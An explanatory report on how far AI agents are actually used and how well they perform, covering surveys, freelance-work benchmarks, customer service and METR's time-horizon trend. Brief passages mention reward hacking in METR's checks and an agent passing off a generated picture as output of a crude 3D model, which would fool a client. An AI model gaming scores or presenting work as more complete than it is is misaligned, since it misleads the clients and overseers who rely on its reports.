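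Studies of output generally find that more code is produced, but their findings on its quality differ. Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, used Cursor's data to study companies after its agent became the default in late 2024 and early 2025. They merged 39 percent more pull requests than expected from the trend at comparable companies, without undoing noticeably more of them. A second study, by He et al. and summarised by Robbes et al., compared open-source projects that had adopted Cursor with similar ones that had not. Adopters worked faster for the first two months, but their code became more complex over time and automatic checkers raised more warnings about it.

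Merged changes are a better measure than lines of code because a person has decided to accept them. Agents do less well on this measure than on automatic tests. Li and colleagues found that projects accepted pull requests by five leading coding agents less often than pull requests by people. In early 2026, METR asked maintainers of three open-source projects to review code by agents from 2024 and 2025 that had passed a standard benchmark's tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half of it. The comparison was somewhat harsh, because the agents had no chance to respond to comments and the maintainers also rejected about a third of the human-written code that the projects had originally accepted.

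Stronger models have probably reduced the number of outright failures since then. In Anthropic's data, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 percent in October 2025 to 19 percent in April 2026, though users may just have moved on to other kinds of work. The remaining burden is review, which grows with the amount of code that agents produce. If agents double the number of pull requests and each still takes half an hour to read, the team must spend twice as long reading. Anthropic warns in its filing that human reviewers may be unable to keep pace, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*. A team that approves changes without reading them will look more productive until the defects appear.

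## Are AI agents doing real work outside software?

AI agents are doing real work outside software, though most of it is narrow. Firms use them to answer customers' questions, process invoices and prepare paperwork, usually with a person checking the result or ready to take over. In tests on paid freelance projects, the best success rate rose from 2.5 percent to 41 percent in about a year, which suggests that agents could soon do much more.

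### Why the surveys disagree

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 give very different answers to how many organisations use agents. Tinkoff and colleagues report that in McKinsey's 2026 survey, 40 percent of respondents at organisations with revenues above a billion dollars said they were scaling agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier, while the share at smaller organisations stayed at 22 percent. VentureBeat, a technology news site, surveyed 140 of its readers and panel members in August 2026, and only 16 percent worked for organisations without autonomous agents (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). LangChain, which sells tools for building agents, found in late 2025 that 57 percent of respondents had agents in production.

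| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, 2026 | Organisations | Has deployed AI agents | 17 percent |
| Census Bureau, December 2025 to May 2026 | American businesses of all sizes | Uses AI of any kind in any business function | 17 to 20 percent |
| Tinkoff and colleagues, May to June 2026 | People at organisations with revenue below $1 billion | Scaling agents in at least one function | 22 percent |
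| Tinkoff and colleagues, May to June 2026 | People at larger organisations | Scaling agents in at least one function | 40 percent |
| LangChain, late 2025 | About 1,300 people, many of whom build agents | Has agents in production | 57 percent |
| Plumb, August 2026 | 140 VentureBeat readers and panel members | Deploys autonomous agents | 84 percent |

The official figure for AI use should be an upper limit on agent use among American businesses, because a firm that uses agents also uses AI. Eurostat's figure for EU companies with at least ten employees was similar, at 20 percent in 2025. Yet four of the six rows in the table are higher.

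Most of the gap comes from which firms responded. Suppose a country has 1,000 firms, 10 large and 990 small, and that 40 percent of the large ones and 5 percent of the small ones use agents. A census would find that about 5 percent of firms use agents. A survey like McKinsey's, in which 36 percent of respondents work at large firms, would report about 18 percent. McKinsey's "smaller" group also includes companies with revenues of several hundred million dollars, which the Census Bureau would count among the largest in the country.

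McKinsey's survey counts an organisation as scaling agents even if it does so in only one business function. IT had the highest share, at 12 percent of all respondents, followed by knowledge management at 11 percent and software engineering at 10, while manufacturing had the lowest at 3, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. McKinsey's definition of an agent also includes coding agents, which 31 percent of large organisations are scaling. The 40 percent figure for large organisations therefore shows only that at least 9 percent are scaling some other kind of agent, although the true share is probably much higher.

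The Census Bureau is the only organisation in the table with nothing to sell. A commercial sponsor can get a high number without distorting anything, because the people it can easily reach are already interested in its subject.

Changes within one survey are more informative than differences between surveys. Among large organisations in McKinsey's survey, the share with no agents fell only from 30 to 27 percent, while the share scaling them rose by 13 points. So the growth came mostly from organisations that had been experimenting a year earlier. Smaller organisations showed no such shift.

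### What the deployed agents were doing

Adoption surveys provide little information about how much an agent does on its own. The interviews and survey that Pan and colleagues conducted between April and November 2025 are more informative. The most common fields in their study were finance, technology and corporate services.

In 16 of the 20 interview cases, engineers had set the sequence of tasks in advance. One of these systems prepares requests for insurers to approve medical treatment. It always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The agent decides how to carry out each stage, but it cannot skip or add stages. Only one of the 20 systems could explore freely, and its builders confined it to an isolated test environment with automatic checks.

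The survey found the same caution, with 68 percent of agents taking at most ten steps before a person intervened and 47 percent taking fewer than five.

Short runs make sense when errors accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 98 percent of the time and cannot recover from mistakes has a 90 percent chance of completing five steps correctly, an 82 percent chance of completing ten, and a 36 percent chance of completing fifty. Real agents notice and correct some of their mistakes, so their success rate falls more slowly.

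Mistakes are easier to notice in programming than in most other work because an agent can run the project's tests. The builders of an AI agent for insurance may learn of an error only when an insurer loses money or a patient's approval is late. This probably explains much of the difference between coding agents and other agents. It also explains why 74 percent of the surveyed teams relied on people to judge their agents' work, and why 15 of the 20 interviewed teams had no formal set of test cases.

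Many builders also kept their agents away from the public. Just over half of the systems served the firm's own employees, who can spot an error before it reaches a customer. Some agents could only read data and write reports for an engineer.

The evidence that these agents helped is weaker. Teams said in interviews that an agent taking several minutes finished about ten times faster than a person, often on chores that busy staff had put off. But only 39 percent of the surveyed teams had compared their agent with existing software or with people doing the job.

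Pan and colleagues recruited people through their professional contacts, a Berkeley course and industry events, and they left out abandoned systems. Their sample therefore leans towards successful projects run by well-connected engineers, yet even those projects kept their agents to short runs under close control. The study predates the strongest current models, so builders may allow longer runs now.

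Company accounts from September 2026 suggest that firms have become choosier about agents. For *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons*, Lazzaro (2026) interviewed executives at four companies that rank high for their use of agents. Salesforce had cut its internal agents from hundreds to a few. The technology services firm Kyndryl spent a year counting its agents before concluding that the count was not very informative. Neither company knows how many of its processes now involve agents.

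The mining company Freeport-McMoRan was more selective from the start. It chose about ten areas where the work was high-volume, laborious and data-heavy. The best result was in sales invoices, which are hard to process because the price depends on the by-products in each load of ore. Over six months, agents processed about $500 million of invoices for one product line. The company reports significant savings but gives no figure, and it plans to extend the system to other products.

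### Did firms lose trust in agents between July and August?

VentureBeat's surveys seem to show a sudden retreat from letting agents change live systems, for example by releasing new code, after automatic checks but without human review. In July 2026, 75 percent of respondents whose organisations deploy agents said they already allowed this for some changes or were preparing to within a year. In August the figure was 56 percent.

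The August group included more people with the final say over AI purchases (53 percent, up from 44). This change, which Plumb considers as a possible explanation, does not account for the drop, because the share fell among these decision-makers too, from 88 to 61 percent. The published figures imply that it fell from about 65 to 50 percent among everyone else. Decision-makers were the more permissive group, so with July's mix of respondents, the August result would have been slightly lower, at about 55 percent.

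Other differences between the two groups could still explain the fall. VentureBeat surveyed a different group of volunteers each month. The share using OpenAI's tools for testing AI systems rose from 31 to 59 percent in the same month. Companies seldom adopt testing software that quickly, so the August respondents probably came from a different set of firms.

The question also counts organisations that only plan to allow unreviewed changes. The 56 percent in August combined 32 percent that already allowed them with 24 percent that planned to. Organisations can easily drop such plans, as they did with expert systems.

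Two such surveys cannot establish a trend, which would take several more rounds or the same people answering each time. However, 552 people answered McKinsey's survey in both 2025 and 2026, and their answers about changes in staff numbers matched those of the full sample, which makes McKinsey's year-on-year comparisons more credible.

At the time of the August survey, about a third of the organisations with agents let some low-risk ones act without review, and 42 percent expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future. Among organisations that test their AI systems before release, 61 percent had seen at least one pass the tests and then cause a failure that reached customers within the past year. Such a failure gives a company good reason to keep requiring human approval.

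### Tests on paid freelance work

Unlike surveys of what firms permit, the Remote Labor Index (RLI) measures what agents can do without help. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, built it with Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers on the marketplace Upwork had already completed for pay, including 3D models, architectural drawings, animation, audio editing and data analysis. The median project took 11.5 hours and paid 200 dollars, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

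In one project, a client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with its rectangular stone replaced by a pointed oval one, plus realistic pictures of it in two kinds of gold. An agent gets the same instructions and files the freelancer got. Three reviewers compare its work with the freelancer's on each project, and the majority decides whether a reasonable client would accept it.

| When | Agent or model | Projects accepted, of 240 | Share |
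|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, autumn 2025 | Manus | 6 | 2.5 percent |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 4.2 percent |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 | 8.3 percent |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 38 | 15.8 percent |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 50 | 20.8 percent |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 51 | 21.3 percent |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 99 | 41.3 percent |

*The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports the November scores from Anthropic's comparisons. The best score has doubled about every three months since launch, but it can double only once more before reaching the 100 percent limit.

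Some of the improvement came from more generous conditions. At launch, agents could spend up to $30 on each project. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, agents in the July tests could spend $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs. A separate critic agent reviewed each piece of work and sent it back for improvement. Customers could make the same arrangements, so the July results are a fair measure of what agents can do, but they exaggerate how much the models alone improved.

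Cost also affects whether a client would benefit. If Fable 5 spent its full 150 dollars on every project and succeeded at 15.8 percent of them, each acceptable result would cost about 950 dollars, compared with an average freelance fee of 633 dollars. With the same budget and Fable 5.2's success rate, each would cost about 363 dollars. Most projects probably cost less than the maximum, but neither figure includes the time the client spends identifying unusable results.

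Checking agents' work can be difficult. In an architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom. The picture was supposed to come from a 3D model, but the model was crude and had no textures. A client who looked only at the picture would have been fooled. The Center for AI Safety also tried an AI judge, which accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's work, while human reviewers accepted 6.25 percent. A firm that relied on an AI judge could therefore think its agents succeeded almost three times as often as they did.

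Coding agents fail more often on tasks that take people longer, and METR's time horizon depends on that pattern. The pattern did not appear on the RLI. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe a piece of music that a skilled person could write down quickly. A forecast that agents will handle 100-hour software tasks therefore does not show that they will handle 100-hour tasks in architecture or music.

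High scores would still not mean that agents could do whole jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the projects in the RLI and two similar tests are well defined and largely self-contained. Somebody has already worked out what the client wants and gathered the files. The RLI also leaves out work that requires direct contact with clients, including customer service and tutoring.

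Epoch AI, a research group, tried to close this gap by testing agents on its own staff's work. It gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report. This score gives credit for each requirement that a piece of work meets, whereas the RLI either accepts a project or rejects it. An article that meets two thirds of an editor's requirements is a useful draft, but the editor cannot publish it. When Epoch tested newer models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, none met its standard for an employee, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

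The two results are compatible. An agent may deliver two fifths of a set of clearly described projects and still fall short in a job where it must find out what colleagues need. Epoch's test covers a few tasks at one unusual organisation, but it is more relevant to a manager deciding whether to replace someone.

Clients are still hiring freelancers. *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study by OpenAI with Upwork, found that demand was shifting between kinds of work and that projects involving AI had larger budgets and more hours. Both companies benefit from that conclusion. Clients may be paying people to do the parts that agents cannot, which the RLI would not capture because it tests agents working alone.

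### Customer service

Customer service is the occupation outside software where firms have gone furthest in letting agents work alone. Many questions are repetitive, a customer who gets a bad answer can often ask for a person, and companies already record how long each conversation takes.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, made the best-known claim. In February 2024 it reported that its assistant, built on OpenAI's models, had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of the company's customer service chats. Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time staff and that customers were as satisfied with it as with human staff. It also said that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25 percent and that the average customer finished in under 2 minutes, down from 11.

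The comparison with 700 people implies less work than it seems to. If each person works 160 hours a month, 700 people would have about three minutes for each of the 2.3 million conversations. Either human staff had been handling several chats at once, or most of the conversations were short.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began hiring people again so that customers could always reach a person. But it also kept expanding its use of its AI assistant, and by late 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time staff and had saved 60 million dollars. Press reports of the reversal are therefore evidence that agents could not replace the whole department, but not that they had failed.

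In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 jobs, saying that a new voice assistant had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The bank workers' union replied that calls were rising and that managers were answering phones to keep up. In August the bank apologised and offered the staff their jobs back, conceding that it had not properly assessed whether it still needed the roles.

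Salesforce made much larger cuts to its support staff and has not reversed them. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in September 2025 that the company had gone from 9,000 support staff to about 5,000 with the help of its own AI agents, though it moved some of the other 4,000 or so to different jobs. Earlier that year, Salesforce reported that its agents resolved 84 percent of 380,000 conversations on its help site and passed only 2 percent to a person. The agents neither resolved nor passed on the remaining 14 percent, about 53,000 conversations. Salesforce sells these agents, so it has a reason to present them well.

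The number of conversations a customer service agent resolves depends heavily on how the vendor defines a resolution. Intercom charges 99 cents for each conversation that its agent, Fin, resolves, so buyers pay nothing for an obvious failure. But Intercom also counts a conversation as resolved if the customer leaves without asking for more help, and some of those customers may have given up or phoned instead.

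Customers who come back after an agent has "resolved" their question can quickly wipe out the savings, as an invented example shows. A firm receives 100 questions, each of which takes a person 10 minutes on average, at 20 dollars an hour. Answering them all costs 333 dollars. If an agent resolves the 60 easiest for 99 cents each, and staff spend 15 minutes on each of the other 40, the total falls to 259 dollars. But if 15 of the 60 customers come back, and each takes a person another 15 minutes, the total rises to 334 dollars and the firm saves nothing, even though the agent's resolution rate is still 60 percent.

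Klarna's claim about repeat enquiries was more important than its claim about 700 jobs, but outsiders cannot check it. The best controlled evidence in this field concerns a less ambitious use of AI, in which a person still conducts every conversation. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 support staff who received suggested replies from an AI system. The staff resolved about 15 percent more problems an hour, and the least experienced gained the most.

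### The five signals outside software

| Signal | Customer service | Routine paperwork | Self-contained projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat use | Strong at the firms that publish figures | Present at some firms, unknown overall | Unknown |
| Paid expansion | Strong in sales, uncertain in savings | Early | Unknown |
| Reduced supervision | Mixed. Agents finish many chats alone, but people take the hard ones | Weak. People usually check the results | Weak. A client must inspect every result |
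| Work outside the showcase | Mixed | Mixed | Improving very quickly, but most projects still fail |
| Outside building | Strong | Moderate. Many firms build their own | Weak |

**Repeat use** is the hardest signal to read, because hardly any firm reports how many of its agents are still running after a year. *AI Agent Statistics* (Sellers, 2026) reports that 71 percent of respondents to one survey said fewer than half of their department's agents reached long-term production. That doesn't necessarily mean agents are little used, because a firm can discard most of its experiments and rely heavily on the rest, as Salesforce did. Better evidence comes from whether firms spend money to keep a system going. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports that 47 percent of respondents to VentureBeat's October survey said their company had replaced the model inside a working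 AI system within the past year and kept the rest of the application. A firm would be unlikely to do that for a system nobody used. General-purpose assistants for the public did much worse, judging by how quickly ChatGPT Agent lost users in 2025.

In customer service, a firm buys the agent but its customers use it, as with QR code menus in restaurants. Klarna's experience suggests that a firm can consider an agent a success for a year or more before complaints about quality change its mind.

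**Paid expansion** is also strongest in customer service. Sierra, a start-up that builds customer service agents for other companies, announced in November 2025 that its annual revenue rate had passed 100 million dollars, less than two years after its launch. That is substantial, but far less than the billions that firms pay for coding agents. The sums are smaller still outside these specialised suppliers, as seen in the modest spending of Claude's business users who do not write code.

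It is less clear whether the buyers profit. In McKinsey's survey, 37 percent of respondents attributed some operating profit to AI, almost the same share as a year earlier, although many more large organisations were scaling agents. Among those using AI in service operations, which include customer service, 38 percent reported lower costs, and most of them put the reduction at 10 percent or less. These answers cover all kinds of AI, so the effect of agents could be larger or smaller. In 2025, 32 percent of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14 percent said it had.

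The clearest example of reduced supervision is customer service, where agents handle many simple questions alone. In most other work, according to the available figures, people still approve results after a few steps.

Agents may be getting harder to maintain. Of the respondents whose companies had swapped models, 70 percent said the change took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 36 percent said more than a month. Only 13 percent found it almost effortless. Pan and colleagues reported the same problem in 2025, when one team kept an old model running alongside its replacement because the new one broke the agent's workflow. A firm that changes models three times a year, at five weeks per change, would spend 15 weeks of engineering a year just to keep the agent working. As with XCON, only a large volume of cases justifies that much work.

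The most encouraging recent result comes from the RLI, whose projects the model makers did not choose. Within about a year, the best agent went from completing almost none of them to completing two fifths. Performance inside firms is less impressive, since most organisations that test their agents have still seen failures reach customers. Success also varies between fields in ways that are hard to predict, so a buyer learns little about an agent's drawings from the quality of its reports. At the RLI's launch, agents did best at sound effects, logos, reports and data retrieval, and their most common fault elsewhere was amateurish quality.

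**Outside building** is common. Sierra and Intercom buy models from other companies and, like i-mode's publishers, earn money from customers who use the finished product. Firms are also spending their own money on agents for internal use, and 17 of the 20 teams Pan and colleagues interviewed wrote their own software instead of using a ready-made framework.

That habit threatens some suppliers. In McKinsey's survey, 32 percent of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product because it could build the same thing itself with coding agents. If this continues, agents for paperwork could spread widely while the companies selling them struggle, and anyone tracking only those companies' sales would miss the spread.

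## How far can past technologies tell us about AI agents?

Past technologies are a fairly good guide to how fast firms will rearrange their work around AI agents, but a poor guide to how fast the agents will improve. The signals that separated earlier false starts from real arrivals are useful only if agents spread in roughly the same way as earlier technologies did. Researchers disagree about whether they will, and both sides can find some support in METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of agents' progress.

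### The case that AI spreads like earlier technologies

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make the fullest argument for comparing AI to past technologies in *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, and they expect AI to have large effects, but over decades, because a new method passes through several stages before it changes how people work. Narayanan illustrates these stages with software in slides of the same title. Researchers invent a method (the language model), companies turn it into a product (a code editor with AI), individuals try it out (by making simple apps), and finally people change what they do (by having software made for one person's needs).

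The last stage is slow because a firm that buys agents has to decide who answers for their mistakes, give them access to its records and redesign jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor point to an estimate that generative AI was assisting with between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of American working hours when about 40 percent of adults had used it. Their main historical example, the forty years factories took to benefit from electric motors, is weaker evidence than it seems, because factories near cheap hydroelectric power reorganised within ten years.

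Reliability also lags behind ability, so an agent that can do a task may still fail at it one time in five. The essay's example is a tool that the medical records company Epic built to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

Liability gives firms a reason to keep people involved even when errors are rare. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about 800 Canadian dollars because its chatbot had misinformed him about bereavement fares. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. If an agent saves a firm 5 dollars a case and each uncaught mistake costs 2,000 dollars, the firm loses money when more than one case in 400 has such a mistake.

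Some readers embraced the essay "AI as Normal Technology" in the summer of 2025, after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor replied that these readers may not have understood the essay, since its argument does not depend on any one model. By the same logic, an impressive model would not refute it. Ordinary firms handing whole functions to agents within a few years would be evidence against it, but few have done so outside programming.

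### The case that AI breaks the pattern

*AI is not normal technology* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the idea of AI as a normal technology is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it is not evidence about AI. Critics of the idea have better arguments than this remark about motives. The essay overlaps heavily, as its author acknowledges, with an earlier reply by the blogger Scott Alexander.

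Any employee with a browser can use an agent without asking a purchasing department, and a new firm can organise itself around agents from its first day. Narayanan's stages allow for this. An employee who drafts letters with an agent is an early adopter, but the firm has adapted only when it needs fewer steps or fewer people to send a letter.

Reliability is also improving quickly. The share of freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index that the best agent completed acceptably rose from 2.5 to 41 percent in about a year. But a client would still have to inspect every project to find the acceptable ones. Liability did not stop Waymo from running cars with nobody at the wheel. Both sides can use that example, because the public could not ride without a safety driver until 2020, 11 years after Google started the project.

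Agents also differ from earlier technologies in that they don't require users to get new hardware, they improve while people use them, and they help build their successors.

Like ChatGPT, agents are cheap to try because they need no new hardware. But people don't always use the technology they have, as the owners of some 50 million WAP phones showed. Heavy use is also expensive. Some AI researchers run up bills of as much as 23,000 dollars a day for coding agents, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* (Udinmwen, 2026).

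Any verdict on AI agents goes out of date sooner because agents can improve while in use. A motor that a factory bought in 1905 worked no better in 1910, but a firm's agent can improve whenever its supplier releases a new model. The web and cloud computing also improved while people used them, so the difference is one of degree. Constant change also creates work for a bank or hospital, which must test each new version even after approving the last one.

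The most serious difference is that agents help build better agents, which spreadsheets and motors did not do. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR reported in November 2026 that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. The published study was heavily redacted, and the author and investor Ramez Naam complains that Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence.

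OpenAI's researchers now write code faster and run more experiments, but the company expects research as a whole to speed up less, because research has many other possible bottlenecks. People there still decide which ideas to pursue. Companies may also choose to go slower. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that OpenAI's chief scientist has said he hopes for a slowdown.

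Faster research brings better agents sooner, but it doesn't shorten the time a hospital needs to approve them, so both sides can be right about different stages. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) separates three events that forecasters often merge: the arrival of a capability, its deployment, and the change in society that follows. It treats the speed of diffusion as one of the main points on which forecasters disagree.

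The RAND report also cites a survey of AI researchers, in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. The survey told respondents to consider feasibility and not adoption in both questions, so the 69-year gap probably reflects the wording of the questions more than expected delays in adoption. Sarma and colleagues instead attribute the later date to full automation requiring deployment as well as capability, which would make the gap a rough expert estimate of how slowly AI will spread.

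### METR's time horizon

The measurement that both sides quote most often covers only capability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task it completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure.

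1. METR collects self-contained tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can mark as passed or failed.
2. It pays specialists with an average of about five years' experience to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people take one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long.
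3. It runs the agent six times on each task. Staff check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score without doing the work.
4. It fits a curve of success against task length and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

The curve can be written as p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50 percent horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A hypothetical agent with h = 4 hours and β = 1 has an 80 percent chance of completing a one-hour task and a 20 percent chance of completing a 16-hour one. Its 80 percent horizon is therefore one hour, a quarter of its 50 percent horizon.

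A two-hour horizon means an even chance of success on average across two-hour tasks, but the chance can vary widely from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### How fast the horizon has grown

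In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and remeasured 14 of the models. The growth column below shows the newer doubling times as yearly multiples.

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
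| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

Progress has clearly sped up since 2024, but the estimate of how much depends on the choice of tasks. The new tasks raised GPT-5's time horizon by 55 percent and cut one GPT-4 version's by 57 percent. Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 4 hours 50 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, with a plausible range of about 3 to 12 hours. A METR researcher discusses the earlier figure in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026).

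METR published its latest result on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The length of task that models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. This is somewhat slower than January's estimate for models since 2024, so the fast trend has continued but has not sped up further.

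If a working week means 40 hours, the result also falls between two forecasts by Cotra, a METR researcher. In January she expected 24 hours by December, which was too low, and in March she guessed over 100, which so far is too high (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

Small differences in the doubling time change an extrapolation a great deal. A working year of 2,000 hours is 5.6 doublings beyond 40 hours. Agents would reach it in the summer of 2028 if the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, and in early 2030 if it doubled every 7 months.

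### Why long horizons are hard to measure

In May 2026 METR warned that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The larger set of January 2026 had 31 tasks of at least eight hours, but METR had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the others. When an agent solves nearly every task, there are too few failures to show the task length at which its success rate falls to half. This is largely why the plausible range for Claude Opus 4.6 was so wide, from about 5 to 66 hours.

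Longer tasks are expensive to create and to time. At an assumed $100 an hour, having three specialists spend 40 hours each on one task would cost $12,000, and 50 such tasks would cost $600,000. Some specialists would fail, and METR would have to pay them too. The November update added much longer tasks, but most of their human completion times are estimates.

Statistical choices also matter more as agents approach the limit of the test. When METR corrected one modelling mistake, the time horizons of recent models fell by up to 20 percent, while those of earlier models changed less (*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026).

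Outsiders have confirmed the trend more firmly than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent however the human times were treated. But if METR's specialists were all unusually fast or slow, by as much as individuals differ, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could be anything from 17 to 92 hours. Counting the attempts at which people failed would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. METR suspects that its horizons are instead too long, because its specialists lack the background of someone who does the work every day.

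Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned the assumption that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they take people longer. Across 228 tasks and 26 models, tasks that take people half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR estimates a time horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, from 2023, and an hour for Claude Sonnet 3.7, from early 2025. Some of the rapid growth between them may reflect this easy stretch of the scale, which is a reason to be careful with the steepest growth estimates.

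### From test tasks to ordinary work

METR says a long time horizon does not mean that agents can do whole jobs. The specialists it compares agents with are more like new hires than experienced staff, its tasks cover few fields, and most jobs involve other people and results that a computer cannot score. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the many people who share METR's chart as a sign that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers.

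The November update tested judgment directly. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs good enough to use. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training helps explain this weakness, since AI companies can automatically reward a model for correct code or mathematics but not for a good choice of research question. Kapoor welcomed the new tests and was not surprised by the results, which fit his argument. The results also bear on the claim that agents will speed up their own development, because choosing what to investigate is part of research.

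OpenAI had reported a similar unevenness two days earlier. Working without help, its agents finished 46 percent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. They succeeded 79 percent of the time at checking training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used figures from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of the work tasks that agents can complete with 80 percent success. He got about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 at Google. The task lengths he extrapolated from METR's chart for the same models were 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly nine and six hours.

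The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Naam derived the METR-style figures from the models' scores on a combined benchmark, and he acknowledges the objection that some requests at work are impossible. If nobody can do one request in ten, an agent has to succeed at 89 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall, so its measured horizon is shorter even though the agent is no less able.

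If horizons at work also doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would amount to a delay of about 18 months. Naam finds that horizons at work are growing more slowly and that the gap has roughly tripled since June, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about reliability. METR's horizon is therefore best read as a rough upper limit on what agents can do unaided at work. It does not measure whether firms buy agents, keep them or stop checking their output.

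### Turning signals into a probability

A forecaster who accepts the comparison with past technologies, even partly, can use Bayes' rule to combine a base rate with the signals. The forecaster converts the base rate to odds, the chance of a real arrival divided by the chance of a false start, and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each signal. This ratio is how often the signal appears among real arrivals divided by how often it appears among false starts. A ratio above 1 raises the odds of arrival, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

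This example uses invented inputs. A technology has a base rate of 30 percent, so the starting odds are 0.3 / 0.7, or 0.43. It has strong repeat use, with a likelihood ratio of 3, and strong paid expansion, with a ratio of 2. But people supervise it almost as closely as before, which has a ratio of 0.5. The three ratios multiply to 3, so the odds become 1.29, which is a probability of 1.29 / 2.29, or 56 percent.

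| Base rate (invented) | Ratios used (invented) | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 3, 2 and 0.5 | 56 percent |
| 10 percent | 3, 2 and 0.5 | 25 percent |
| 30 percent | 3 and 0.5 | 39 percent |
| 10 percent | 3 and 0.5 | 14 percent |

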